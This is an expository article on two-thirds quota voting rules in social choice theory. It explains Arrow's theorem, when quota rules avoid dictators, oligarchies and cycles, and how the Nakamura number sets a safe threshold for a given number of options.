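# Two-thirds quota rules: when they avoid dictatorship, and how to set a threshold for many stakeholders

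## What a two-thirds quota rule is and what counts as a dictator

A two-thirds quota rule combines many people's rankings into a group verdict. It compares options two at a time and places one above the other only when about two-thirds of the voters prefer it. Social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy, studies such rules for making group decisions from members' preferences. Since the economist Kenneth Arrow's work, researchers in the field have asked whether each rule lets a single voter dictate the result.

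A two-thirds rule has no dictator if all votes count equally and there are at least two voters, because one person can never make up two-thirds of such a group. However, the rule does not produce a full ranking of the options, and it can produce cycles (a over b, b over c, c over a). A threshold of "at least two-thirds" rules out cycles for groups of every size only when there are two options, while "more than two-thirds" rules them out for up to three.

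### Voters, options and the quota

Under a quota rule, n voters each rank m options from best to worst, and the rule places option x above option y when at least q voters prefer x to y. The number q is the quota. If neither option reaches the quota against the other, the pair stays unsettled. A two-thirds quota rule sets q at about two-thirds of n, which means four voters out of five, or 67 out of 100. Theorists call the outcome a "social preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* point out that this is a technical term, and it does not presuppose that a group has beliefs or desires of its own.

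A workable quota must be more than half the number of voters, n. Otherwise, one group of voters could choose x over y while a separate group chose y over x. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) gives an example with five voters and a quota of three. Any two groups large enough to pass a proposal share at least one voter, who cannot prefer both x to y and y to x. With a quota of four, any two such groups share at least three voters.

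When there are only two options, there is a strong case that quota rules are the only reasonable ones. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, states a version of Kenneth May's 1952 theorem. If a rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never drops an option because it gained support, then it is a quota rule with q above half of n. Someone designing a vote on two options therefore only has to choose q, but problems arise once there are three or more options.

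A two-thirds rule must specify which voters to count when calculating the share. The definition above counts all n voters, but *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) describes a supermajority rule that counts only the voters who have a preference between the two options. Suppose that five of nine voters prefer x, one prefers y and three are indifferent. Then x fails if all voters count, because it has five-ninths of them, but passes with five-sixths if the indifferent voters are excluded. Below, the share is always a share of all n voters, and rankings contain no ties unless the text says otherwise.

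### Condorcet's cycle, and why "at least" differs from "more than"

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic difficulty in 1785, and Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* illustrated it with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the options. Three voters rank three options. Voter 1 ranks them abc (a first, c last), voter 2 bca and voter 3 cab. Comparing the options in pairs gives the following:

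| Comparison | Voters who agree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 and 3 | 2/3 |
| b over c | 1 and 2 | 2/3 |
| c over a | 2 and 3 | 2/3 |

A group preference that runs in a circle like this is called a cycle. Every link has the support of exactly two-thirds of the voters, so an "at least two-thirds" rule produces this cycle too, although it is usually presented as a problem for majority voting. A "more than two-thirds" rule raises the quota for three voters from two to three. No link reaches that quota, so all three pairs stay unsettled.

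The same thing happens in large groups. If 300 voters split evenly among the three rankings, each link has 200 votes. A quota of "at least two-thirds" (q = 200) accepts all three links and so produces a cycle. Raising the quota to "more than two-thirds" (q = 201) blocks this cycle and every other cycle among three options. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c cannot also prefer c to a, so each voter supports at most two of the three links. The 300 voters can therefore cast at most 600 votes for the links, but a cycle would need 603, or 201 for each link.

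When n is not a multiple of three, the two wordings give the same quota (67 for 100 voters), so the choice between them makes no difference. Careless rounding can be more harmful, since a threshold of "66 per cent" lets 66 voters out of 100 decide a comparison. If 34 of them rank the options abc, 33 rank them bca and 33 rank them cab, then a beats b with 67 votes, b beats c with 67 and c beats a with 66, which is again a cycle.

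Cycles matter because they can leave a group with nothing to pick. An option is unbeaten when no other option reaches the quota against it. In Condorcet's example under "at least two-thirds", each option loses to another, so none is unbeaten. According to *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011), every finite list of options contains an unbeaten one if and only if the group preference is acyclic, meaning it has no cycles. "More than two-thirds" guarantees this for three options but not for four or more, because the threshold that excludes cycles rises with the number of options. Holliday and Kelley consider that threshold impractically high for many votes when there are more than a few options.

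### Arrow's theorem and the condition that the quota rule gives up

Arrow, who was still a graduate student, asked whether some cleverer procedure could escape Condorcet's problem. Earlier writers had taken particular voting methods and studied their properties. Arrow went the other way: he wrote down the properties first and asked which methods have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in what has become their standard form:

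- **Any rankings.** The procedure returns a result whatever combination of rankings the voters hand in.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter prefers x to y, the group places x above y.
- **Independence.** The group's verdict on x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two. If some voters change their minds about a third option, the verdict on x and y stays the same.
- **Social ordering.** The result is a complete and transitive ranking, ties allowed. Complete means that it compares every two options. Transitive means that if x stands at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x stands at least as high as z.
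- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no procedure meets all five. (The theorem also presupposes at least two voters, since a lone voter is trivially a dictator.)

The two-thirds quota rule accepts any rankings, and a unanimous preference always reaches the quota. The count for x against y uses no information about any third option. With two or more equal votes, nobody reaches two-thirds alone. The rule must therefore violate the remaining condition on the list, social ordering.

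A quota rule can fail to produce a full ranking even without a cycle. Suppose that five voters use a quota of four, and that three of them rank the options abc, one bca and one cab. Four voters prefer a to b, and four prefer b to c, so the rule settles both pairs. A transitive ranking would then have to put a above c, but only three voters prefer a to c, so the rule leaves that pair unsettled. Option a is still unbeaten, which is enough if the group only needs a winner. If the group required a full ranking for every possible set of ballots and kept Arrow's other conditions, it would again have a dictator.

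Simple majority voting gives up the same condition. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove the stronger result that, for every procedure that compares all pairs and meets the other four conditions, some set of ballots yields a preference cycle through all the options. This is consistent with the claim that "more than two-thirds" avoids cycles among three options, because they use the word "cycle" more broadly. They count a loop as a cycle if at least one step is a strict preference, even if the others are ties, whereas here every step must be a strict preference. If unsettled pairs are read as ties, the five-voter example is a cycle in their sense, with a above b, b above c, and c level with a.

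### Decisive coalitions, dictators, oligarchies and vetoers

A voting rule can concentrate power in several ways short of dictatorship, and anyone judging a threshold needs to tell them apart. The basic concept is the decisive coalition, a set of voters whose shared preference for one option over another always becomes the whole group's preference, whatever the other voters want. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the idea to Arrow and uses it to restate his no-dictator condition as the requirement that no single voter is a decisive coalition. With five voters and a two-thirds quota, any four voters form a decisive coalition, but no three do.

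A **dictator** is a voter who is decisive alone. In the simplest case, the rule copies voter 1's ranking and ignores the other four voters. Voter 1 is also a dictator if the rule follows voter 1's preferences and consults the others only where voter 1 is indifferent.

An **oligarchy** is a decisive coalition in which each member can also block. Suppose the five voters adopt a rule that ranks x above y exactly when voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer x to y. Those three decide any comparison on which they agree, any one of them can block a ranking, and the preferences of voters 4 and 5 have no effect. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, calls this a liberum veto oligarchy. The definition includes dictatorship, where the oligarchy has one member, and unanimity rule, where it contains every voter.

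A **vetoer** is a voter without whose agreement no option can go above another. Every oligarch is one, but a vetoer need not belong to any oligarchy. Suppose the rule asks for four votes out of five and insists that voter 1's be among them. Voter 1 can then block everything and carry nothing without three allies, while each of the others is replaceable. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) has the apt name "quasi-dictator" for a voter who holds a veto but needs partners to pass anything. (The same paper uses "oligarchy" for a rule that follows the majority within a fixed group. No member of such a group of three has a veto, so the word does not carry over.)

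A two-thirds quota rule gives individual voters a veto only in very small groups. With two voters, or with three if the rule requires more than two-thirds, the quota is the whole group, so everyone has a veto. With four or more voters, the others can always reach the quota without any one person. This assumes equal votes, since a voter with enough weight can have a veto or even be a dictator.

A rule can pass Arrow's test and still heavily favour one voter. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) describes an "override rule" for choosing a single winner. One designated voter's favourite wins unless n − 1 of the n voters name the same option, in which case that option wins. With five voters, the designated voter gets their way unless the other four all agree on a different option, so the rule is not formally a dictatorship. A stricter standard, which Grossi and others call anonymity,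 requires the result to stay the same when voters swap ballots. Anonymity excludes dictators, the override rule and vetoes held only by particular voters, and a quota rule with equal votes satisfies it.

### What the word "dictator" does not mean

Under Arrow's definition, a dictator need not hold office, give orders, or even know of the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a film character who takes on the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig joins a committee of three that votes by majority. Because he always agrees with a neighbour, two of the three votes always go his way, and he meets the formal definition of a dictator. He would also meet it under "at least two-thirds", since two votes out of three suffice. This result depends on restricting the possible ballots. If any combination of rankings can arise, there are cases in which Zelig disagrees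 with both colleagues and loses. A dictator must then be someone who prevails even when everyone else is opposed, which is much closer to what most people would object to.

Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, is right that the definition involves no coercion of other voters. He also argues that the dictator can be a voter who is pivotal "by chance", so that Arrow's theorem leaves room for a fair ranked voting system. This is a mistake, because being pivotal doesn't make a voter a dictator. A voter is pivotal when changing that voter's ballot alone would change the result, and in a close vote somebody usually is. If four of five voters prefer x to y under a quota of four, each of the four is pivotal, because x would fall short of the quota if any one of them switched, but they cannot all be dictators. Arrow's definition fixes one voter before anyone votes and requires that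 voter to prevail for every possible set of ballots.

Two proofs of the theorem show how a dictator differs from a voter who happens to decide one close vote. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, calls a set of ballots dictatorial when the group ranking matches some voter's ranking and no voter with a different ranking could change it alone. If all five voters submit abc, for example, that set of ballots is dictatorial under any rule that respects unanimity, which is harmless. Bonifacio shows that a rule is dictatorial only if every possible set of ballots is. The proof in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) works directly with pivotal voters and concludes that one voter is the only person who can ever be pivotal, on any pair of options.

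### Quotas on pairs and approval thresholds

"Two-thirds support" can also refer to an approval threshold, which accepts each option that at least two-thirds of voters find acceptable, without comparing options. This can give different results from a two-thirds quota on pairs. Suppose nine voters all find both a and b acceptable, and five of them prefer a. The approval threshold accepts both options, while the quota leaves the pair unsettled. Now suppose six of the nine prefer a to b, but only two find either one acceptable. The quota places a above b, while the approval threshold rejects both.

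Approval thresholds cannot produce a cycle, because they judge each option separately instead of comparing options in pairs. If each of Condorcet's three voters accepts their top two options, then a, b and c each have two approvals out of three. A threshold of "at least two-thirds" accepts all of them, and "more than two-thirds" accepts none. A ranking does not show which options a voter finds acceptable, so the group has to choose between the two methods before designing the ballot. If the accepted options exclude one another, as three candidates for one post do, the group still has to choose among them.

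## Decide whether the vote must produce a ranking or only a choice

A funding panel that pays for projects in order until the money runs out needs a full ranking, while a committee filling one post needs only a winner. Anyone designing a vote should decide which of these the group needs before arguing about the threshold, because Arrow's theorem assumes that it needs a ranking. Arrow knew that this was a demanding requirement and, as Kretz and Puppe (2025) point out in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, he accepted that it would be enough for a group to be able to choose.

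How far a rule concentrates power depends on how orderly the group's preference must be. The most demanding requirement is a social ordering. A weaker one is that strict preference be transitive, so if the group puts x above y and y above z, it must put x above z. The same need not hold for pairs it leaves unsettled. The weakest requirement only rules out cycles. Each requirement restricts how decisive coalitions may overlap, and the overlap determines who holds power. The table gives the results for a finite number of voters and at least three options, when the rule accepts any rankings from voters and satisfies Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions.

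| Required of the group's preference | Condition on decisive coalitions | Who holds power | Quota rules that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social ordering | Overlaps are decisive, and one of any two opposing camps is decisive | A dictator | None |
| Transitive strict preference | The overlap of any two is itself decisive | An oligarchy | Unanimity only |
| No cycles | Any m of them share at least one voter | No fixed person, if the quota is below n − 1 or equal to it | Quotas high enough for m options |

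### A full ranking needs a dictator

Take five voters, and suppose that voters 1 to 4 form a decisive coalition. Cut the coalition in half and consider these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | xyz |
| 3 and 4 | yzx |
| 5 | zxy |

Voters 1 to 4 all prefer y to z, so the group ranks y above z. If the result must be a social ordering, it must also rank x relative to y. If x ranks at least as high as y, then x also ranks above z, although only voters 1 and 2 prefer x to z. If x ranks below y, it does so although only voters 3 and 4 prefer y to x. In both cases, half of the coalition has prevailed over everyone else.

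If a coalition gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it can get its way on every pair. Suppose voters 1 and 2 prefer x to z, the other three prefer z to x, and the collective ranking puts x above z. By independence, it does so whenever the voters split this way on that pair. Now suppose voters 1 and 2 rank the options xzy, while the others put z first and order x and y however they like. The collective ranking puts x above z by independence, and z above y because everyone agrees on that, so it must put x above y. Since the other three could rank x and y either way, voters 1 and 2 are decisive on x over y. Similar steps extend their power to every other pair. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, credit this "field expansion lemma" to the economist Amartya Sen.

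One half of the original coalition, a pair of voters, is therefore decisive. By the same argument, one voter in that pair is decisive alone, which makes that voter a dictator.

Mathematicians call a family of coalitions that behaves in this way an ultrafilter. It has four properties:

- The empty coalition is not in the family.
- A coalition in the family stays in it when more voters join.
- If two coalitions are in the family, so is their overlap.
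- However the voters divide into two camps, one of the camps is in the family.

A two-thirds rule can leave neither side of a split decisive. With ten voters and a quota of seven, this happens when they divide six to four. Kirman and Sondermann (1972) and Hansson (1976) proved that if a rule produces a social ordering and meets Arrow's other conditions, apart from the ban on dictators, its decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter, so one side of every split is decisive. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* explains that Arrow's theorem follows at once, because an ultrafilter on a finite set of voters always contains a coalition of one, and that voter is a dictator.

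The theorem does not specify what happens when the dictator is indifferent. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) shows that a second voter then decides, and if that voter is also indifferent, a third, and so on down a fixed list. If the group must also prefer x to y whenever at least one voter does and no voter prefers y to x, the list includes every voter. With five voters, exactly 120 rules are then possible, one for each order of the voters.

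### Transitive strict preference creates an oligarchy

The halving argument breaks down if the group may leave x and y unsettled, because then neither half of the coalition has won anything. The overlap property survives, however. Bossert and Suzumura prove this by taking two decisive coalitions, M and M′, and giving their members these preferences:

- Voters in both coalitions rank the options zxy.
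- Voters only in M put z and y above x.
- Voters only in M′ put x above y and z.

Everyone in M prefers z to x, so the group puts z above x. Everyone in M′ prefers x to y, so the group puts x above y. If the group's strict preference is transitive, it must also put z above y. Voters outside the overlap of M and M′ could rank z and y either way, so the overlap alone has decided this pair. By the field expansion lemma, the overlap is a decisive coalition.

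A filter is a family of coalitions that includes the whole electorate and has the first three properties of an ultrafilter. With finitely many voters, repeatedly taking overlaps of decisive coalitions leaves a smallest one, which lies inside all the others. Each of its members has a veto. If the group ever put x above y against a member's wishes, the voters who prefer x to y would have prevailed over everyone else on that pair. By the lemma, they would then be a decisive coalition without that member, which is impossible because every decisive coalition contains the smallest one. The smallest decisive coalition is therefore an oligarchy. This is Gibbard's theorem (1969), and it means that relaxing the social ordering to this extent replaces one dictator with a group of vetoers.

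The oligarchy remains even if the group declares unsettled pairs incomparable instead of tied. Bossert and Suzumura show that even a fully transitive group preference yields only a filter once some pairs may remain incomparable, and that every filter arises from some rule of this kind.

The members of an oligarchy can have unequal power. In one of Eisermann's examples with three voters, voters 1 and 2 together decide any pair of options on which they agree. If voter 2 is indifferent, voter 1 decides alone, but if voter 1 is indifferent, voter 2 needs voter 3's agreement. Anyone checking a constitution for concentrated power should therefore look at who can block a proposal and at what happens when members abstain or have no preference.

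With equal votes, an oligarchy must include everybody, since nothing distinguishes its members from the rest. Unanimity is then the only possibility.

### Infinite electorates and "invisible dictators"

Repeated halving reaches a single person only because the number of voters is finite. Fishburn showed in 1970 that, with infinitely many voters, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, including the ban on dictators. Kirman and Sondermann explained that this is possible because an ultrafilter on an infinite set need not contain any coalition of one.

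Such a rule is much less equal than it sounds. If you divide the voters into a hundred groups in any way you like, exactly one group is decisive. If you divide that group again, one of the smaller groups is decisive, and so on, but the decisive group never shrinks to a single voter. Kirman and Sondermann described these groups as closing in on an "invisible dictator", a limit point that is not a voter. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) studies these points in a space called the Stone–Čech compactification, which adds ideal limit points to the set of actual voters. Bossert and Suzumura reply that a dictatorial feature in another space does not make the rule itself dictatorial. They are right by Arrow's definition, but the decisive group can still override the other ninety-nine whenever its members agree.

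Nobody can write such a rule down, either. The proof that free ultrafilters (those with no coalition of one) exist relies on non-constructive methods such as the axiom of choice. According to *Computability of simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2007), an algorithm can tell which coalitions belong to an ultrafilter only if the ultrafilter is dictatorial. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* constructs an infinite electorate that a computer can describe, but for which any non-dictatorial rule of this kind would contain enough information to solve the halting problem. No algorithm can solve this problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops.

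Rules without vetoers are also possible in infinite electorates. In Kumabe and Mihara's example, a coalition wins if it contains all but finitely many voters. The voters shared by any two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition, so strict preference is transitive, but no individual has a veto. The rule makes no sense in a finite electorate, where every coalition, even the empty one, would win because it leaves out only finitely many voters.

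Economists do have uses for infinite electorates. Kumabe and Mihara mention an endless series of future generations, and a finite group of people facing infinitely many possible states of the world. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) notes, however, that Herzberg and Eckert found conditions under which dictatorship returns even in infinite populations, when people vote on connected statements instead of ranking options. None of this helps with an actual vote, because the number of voters is finite and twenty halvings are enough to reduce even a million of them to one.

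### Ruling out cycles leaves room for a quota

A short count confirms that no quota below unanimity can guarantee transitive strict preference when there are three or more options. Two coalitions of q voters may overlap in only 2q − n voters, which is fewer than q whenever q is less than n. Give the voters these ballots, placing any further options at the bottom:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
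| 2q − n | abc |
| n − q | bca |
| n − q | cab |

The earlier example with five voters and a quota of four follows this pattern. Exactly q voters prefer a to b, and exactly q prefer b to c, so the group ranks a above b and b above c. But only the 2q − n voters in the first row prefer a to c, so the group does not rank a above c.

With ten voters and a quota of seven, the rows contain four, three and three voters. (Seven is the quota for ten voters under both "at least" and "more than" two-thirds.) The comparisons come out as follows:

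| Comparison | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 7 to 3 | a above b |
| b against c | 7 to 3 | b above c |
| c against a | 6 to 4 | unsettled |

Option a is the only unbeaten option, although six of the ten voters prefer c to it. Those six have a real complaint, but any other choice would provoke a larger one, since seven voters prefer a to b and seven prefer b to c. The group has a winner only because a majority of six to four falls short of the quota. With a quota of six, c would beat a, creating a cycle with no unbeaten option.

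The no-cycles requirement also depends on overlap between coalitions. Each link in a cycle needs the support of a decisive coalition, and no single voter can support every link. So there can be no cycle among m options if any m decisive coalitions share a member. In the ten-voter case, each coalition of seven leaves out three people. Three coalitions leave out at most nine, so at least one voter belongs to all three. Four coalitions may have no member in common, and cycles become possible with four options. Kumabe and Mihara, extending a theorem by Nakamura, show that an unbeaten option always exists exactly when there are fewer options than the smallest number of decisive coalitions with no member in common.

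Gibbard's theorem assumes transitive strict preference, which requires the overlap to be decisive. Avoiding cycles is a much milder requirement because the overlap only has to contain at least one voter. That voter can be a different person each time and gains no special power from being in the overlap, so a quota rule can avoid both cycles and vetoers.

The overlap test assumes that extra votes for an option never hurt it, which is true of quota rules but not of every rule. Bossert and Suzumura describe a rule for seven voters and three options that places x above y if nobody prefers y, or if exactly five voters prefer x and two prefer y. It never produces a cycle, but x beats y by five to two and not by six to one. No coalition of five is decisive in the usual sense, because its success depends on how the other two vote.

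### How the group's choice changes with the menu

If the vote only has to produce a choice, the group can choose the unbeaten options from whatever list is in front of it. Theorists call such a list a menu. Menus change in practice, as when a candidate withdraws or someone adds a late proposal, so it matters whether the choices from different menus fit together. In the ten-voter example they are:

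| Menu | Options chosen |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | a and c |
| a, b, c | a |

**Contraction** requires an option chosen from a menu to remain chosen from any smaller menu that still includes it. Option a is chosen from the full menu and from both pairs that contain it, so the condition holds. It also holds whenever the vote chooses every unbeaten option, because removing other options cannot cause an unbeaten option to be beaten.

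**Expansion** requires that if an option is chosen from both of two menus, it is also chosen when the menus are combined. Option a again passes, as any such option would, because if nothing on either menu beats an option, nothing on the combined menu does.

**Strong expansion** fails. This condition requires that if the choice from a larger menu includes any option from a smaller menu, everything chosen from the smaller menu is also chosen from the larger one. The group chooses both a and c when those are the only options. It also chooses a from the full menu, so it should choose c there too, but it doesn't because b beats c.

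Because of this failure, the order of votes can change the outcome. Suppose a chair puts a against b first and discards b as the loser. The final vote between a and c is then unsettled, and both survive. If b stays on the list until the end, only a survives. A chair can therefore rescue c by arranging an early vote on b. The simplest protection is to collect full rankings and compare all the options at once, so that a beaten option still counts against the others.

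Every quota below unanimity that avoids cycles violates the Aizerman condition for some set of ballots. This condition requires that dropping options the group did not choose never brings new options into its choice. In the example, dropping b brings in c. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) sets out the known correspondences between choices and preferences that explain this result. Choices satisfy contraction and expansion exactly when they come from an acyclic preference, and they satisfy contraction and strong expansion exactly when they come from a full ordering. Between these two cases, choices satisfy contraction, expansion and the Aizerman condition exactly when they come from a transitive strict preference, which no quota below unanimity guarantees.

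### A stricter independence condition

Kretz and Puppe question whether the quota rule gives up only the social ordering and keeps independence intact, as it has seemed to do so far. In their model, each voter indicates which options they would choose from every menu, instead of submitting a ranking, and the group has to produce choices of the same kind. Under their independence condition, whether the group may choose x from a menu depends only on which voters would choose x from that menu. They also require that extra support never hurt an option, that the group follow its members when all their choices agree, and that the group meet the same standard of consistency as its members.

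Under these conditions, requiring only an acyclic preference instead of a social ordering does not avoid dictatorship. Kretz and Puppe prove that if every voter's choices and the group's choices must come from acyclic preferences, the only possible rule is a dictatorship. With four or more options, expansion alone gives one voter complete control over the choice from every menu except the full list. On the full list, that voter can still force any option into the group's choice but cannot always keep others out.

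If contraction is paired with the Aizerman condition instead of expansion, oligarchies become possible. The group may then choose any option that at least one member of the oligarchy would choose. With equal votes, everyone is a member, so an option is excluded only when nobody would choose it.

Brandt and Dong instead call contraction the "main culprit" in the impossibility results. They point to rules that satisfy expansion without a dictator, such as the top cycle, which deletes every majority preference that forms part of a cycle and then picks the unbeaten options. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the top cycle uses the voters' pairwise preferences within the menu, which Kretz and Puppe's condition forbids. Which consistency condition appears to cause the impossibility depends on how much ballot information the rule may use.

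Quota rules reappear in Kretz and Puppe's model when the group's choices no longer have to be consistent across menus. The remaining requirements are that the group always choose something and that voters, and the options on a menu, be treated equally. The rules that meet these conditions accept each option that a fixed share of voters would choose. That share must be low enough that some option always reaches it, which means at most about one-third with three options and a large group. An option is therefore excluded only when about two-thirds or more of the voters do not choose it.

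With ten voters and three options, the acceptance quota can be at most four, since ten people who each choose at least one option must give some option four votes. The group then rejects an option only if at least seven people do not choose it. For menus of two, the quota could rise to five, but contraction would fail in the ten-voter example because the group would choose a from the full menu and only c from the pair a and c. Keeping the quota at four for both menu sizes avoids this. It also happens to give the same choice from every menu as the pairwise quota of seven.

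The two rules give different results when there is a compromise candidate. Suppose five voters rank the options abc and five rank them cba. Under the pairwise quota of seven, all three options are unbeaten. Under an acceptance quota of four, a and c have five votes each from the full menu, while b has none and drops out. Yet the group would choose b from either pair, because b has five votes against a alone and five against c alone. The acceptance rule therefore violates expansion, and supporters of compromise are likely to object.

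If two of the cba voters switch to cab, seven voters prefer a to b, so the pairwise rule now excludes b. The group has changed its decision about b, although the two voters still choose c from the full menu and everyone else's choice is also unchanged. Kretz and Puppe use a two-voter version of this example against the rule that excludes an option only if everyone prefers some other option to it. They conclude that Gibbard's oligarchic rules have a doubtful claim to be "possibilities" for independent aggregation. The same reasoning applies to pairwise quotas. A quota high enough to prevent cycles has no dictator and meets the other conditions of their theorem, so it must violate their version of independence.

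How much this matters depends on whether their version of Arrow's condition is the right one, and Kretz and Puppe themselves call it "undoubtedly strong". Arrow's original condition allowed the choice from a menu to depend on how voters rank all the options on it, and excluded only rankings of unavailable options. The pairwise quota satisfies this original condition. In the example, a and b are both on the menu, and it's hard to see why the group should ignore seven people who prefer a to b just because some of them like c even more.

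Kretz and Puppe also propose a weaker condition, under which the group's choice from a menu may depend on everything the voters would choose from that menu, but on nothing else. The pairwise quota also fails this condition, for the same reason. Approval voting, which chooses whichever options have the most supporters, satisfies it but can choose inconsistently across menus. If Condorcet's three voters each support only their favourite, all three options tie on the full menu, yet each loses to one of the others when only those two remain. *A Comment on Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Sandroni and Sandroni, 2021) finds that a group can aggregate choices under almost any consistency condition weaker than the one equivalent to a full ordering. Kretz and Puppe answer that the resulting rules are still "almost" dictatorial.

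The ballot is a reasonable guide to which condition the rule should meet. If voters submit rankings, the rule can use their comparisons between options without bringing in anything irrelevant. The weaker condition is then enough, and a pairwise quota escapes Arrow's theorem for a group that needs only a choice. If the ballot asks only which options people would choose, the group has no pairwise comparisons to count and must use an approval threshold. Kretz and Puppe show that, even if every voter approves at least one option, a large group can be sure of accepting something only if the threshold is no higher than about one-third for three options, or one-quarter for four. With a two-thirds approval threshold, the group may not accept any option.

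## Set the threshold by the number of options

If a group only needs to make a choice, its pairwise quota has to be high enough to prevent cycles, and how high that is depends on the number of options. With n voters and m options, a quota rule is free of cycles for every possible set of rankings exactly when

q > n(m − 1)/m.

With two options, the quota must exceed half of the voters; with three, two-thirds; with four, three-quarters; and with ten, nine-tenths. A lower quota can be safe only if the designer knows more about the voters, such as that their preferences are similar.

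Several economists arrived at this formula in the 1970s, and Pongou and Tondji (2020) list their results side by side in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*. Craven (1971) assumed that voters rank the options without ties, while Greenberg (1979) allowed ties. Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, required only that no voter's preferences contain a cycle. The threshold is the same in all three cases. Nakamura (1979) extended the result to rules under which a coalition's size does not determine whether it is decisive.

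### Why the formula holds

Suppose the group preference contains a cycle. The cycle has at most m links, and at least q of the n voters support each link, so at most n − q voters fail to support each one. That makes at most m(n − q) failures over the whole cycle. If m(n − q) < n, at least one voter supports every link, which is impossible because a voter's ranking can't contain a cycle. So there can be no cycle when m(n − q) < n, and rearranging this inequality gives the formula.

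Now suppose that m(n − q) is at least n. It is then possible to split the voters into m groups of at most n − q people each. Give the first group any ranking of the options. Give each later group the ranking of the group before it, with the top option moved to the bottom. With ten voters, four options and a quota of seven, the groups can have at most three members:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
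|---|---|
| 3 | abcd |
| 3 | bcda |
| 2 | cdab |
| 2 | dabc |

Only the second group prefers b to a, so a beats b by seven votes to three. Only the third prefers c to b, so b beats c by eight to two. Likewise, c beats d by eight to two and d beats a by seven to three. Only one group opposes any given link, and no group has more than n − q members, so every link reaches the quota and the cycle is complete.

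With three options, a quota of seven always leaves this group an unbeaten option, but in this example it leaves none. Raising the quota to eight, the smallest whole number above three-quarters of ten, removes two of the links, so both a and b are unbeaten.

The first half of the proof assumes nothing about the voters except that none of them supports every link of a cycle. Voters may therefore rank options as tied or leave some pairs uncompared, as Kumabe and Mihara also allow, as long as the quota is a share of all n voters.

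### Four options and a cycle with 75 per cent support

The four-option cycle is easiest to see with 1,000 voters in four equal groups of 250, one for each of the rankings above. The comparisons that form the cycle are as follows:

| Comparison | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 750 to 250 | 75% |
| b over c | 750 to 250 | 75% |
| c over d | 750 to 250 | 75% |
| d over a | 750 to 250 | 75% |

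A two-thirds rule accepts all four results. If the group starts with a, it can replace a with d, d with c, c with b and b with a, each by a vote of three to one, and end where it began. Whichever option it stops at, 750 people prefer one particular alternative. A threshold of "at least three-quarters" doesn't help, because each majority is exactly three-quarters, but a quota of 751 blocks all four results.

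With more options, even larger majorities can form a cycle. If five equal groups rank five options in rotated order, each option in the cycle beats the next with 80 per cent support. With ten groups and ten options, the support rises to 90 per cent. A large majority on each comparison is therefore no evidence that the results are consistent with one another.

### The Nakamura number

The Nakamura number is the smallest number of decisive coalitions with no member common to all of them. It is the limit in the theorem that Kumabe and Mihara extended, and it is convenient for judging an existing threshold because a rule is safe only when there are fewer options than this number.

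Under a quota rule, each coalition of q voters leaves out n − q voters. Several such coalitions have no common member only if every voter is missing from at least one of them, which requires at least n/(n − q) coalitions. The Nakamura number is therefore n/(n − q), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 voters and a quota of 66, a winning coalition can leave out up to 33 people, so three coalitions can together leave out everybody. The Nakamura number is therefore 3, and the rule is safe for two options but not for three. Raising the quota by one vote, to 67, means each coalition leaves out at most 32 people and three coalitions leave out at most 96. At least three voters then belong to all three coalitions, so the Nakamura number rises to 4 and the rule is safe for three options.

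For 1,000 voters, the smallest safe quotas are:

| Options | Smallest safe quota | Voters needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 501 | 500 |
| 3 | 667 | 334 |
| 4 | 751 | 250 |
| 5 | 801 | 200 |
| 10 | 901 | 100 |
| 20 | 951 | 50 |
| 100 | 991 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The last column shows how a higher quota makes blocking easier. At the smallest safe quota, any group with at least 1/m of the voters can prevent one option from being placed above another. With ten options, 100 people out of 1,000 have that power. If the voters split into ten equal groups with rotated rankings, each link of the potential cycle gets 900 votes, one short of the quota. No comparison reaches the quota, so all ten options are unbeaten. The formula guarantees at least one unbeaten option, but there may be several.

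### What counts as an option

The status quo counts as an option if the group can keep it. A committee that considers three proposals and may also reject them all has four options, so it needs a threshold of more than three-quarters. Amendments also count if they are alternatives to the original proposals and the group compares them all.

Pongou and Tondji quote Rousseau's 1762 advice that the more serious a question is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. The formula instead bases the threshold on the number of options. To rule out cycles, a decision among ten options needs more than nine-tenths of the vote and a decision between two needs only more than half, however serious either decision is. The United States Senate, for example, requires a two-thirds vote to remove a federal official from office. Because the only options are to convict or not, the risk of cycles can't justify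 a threshold that high, although there may be other good reasons to make removal difficult.

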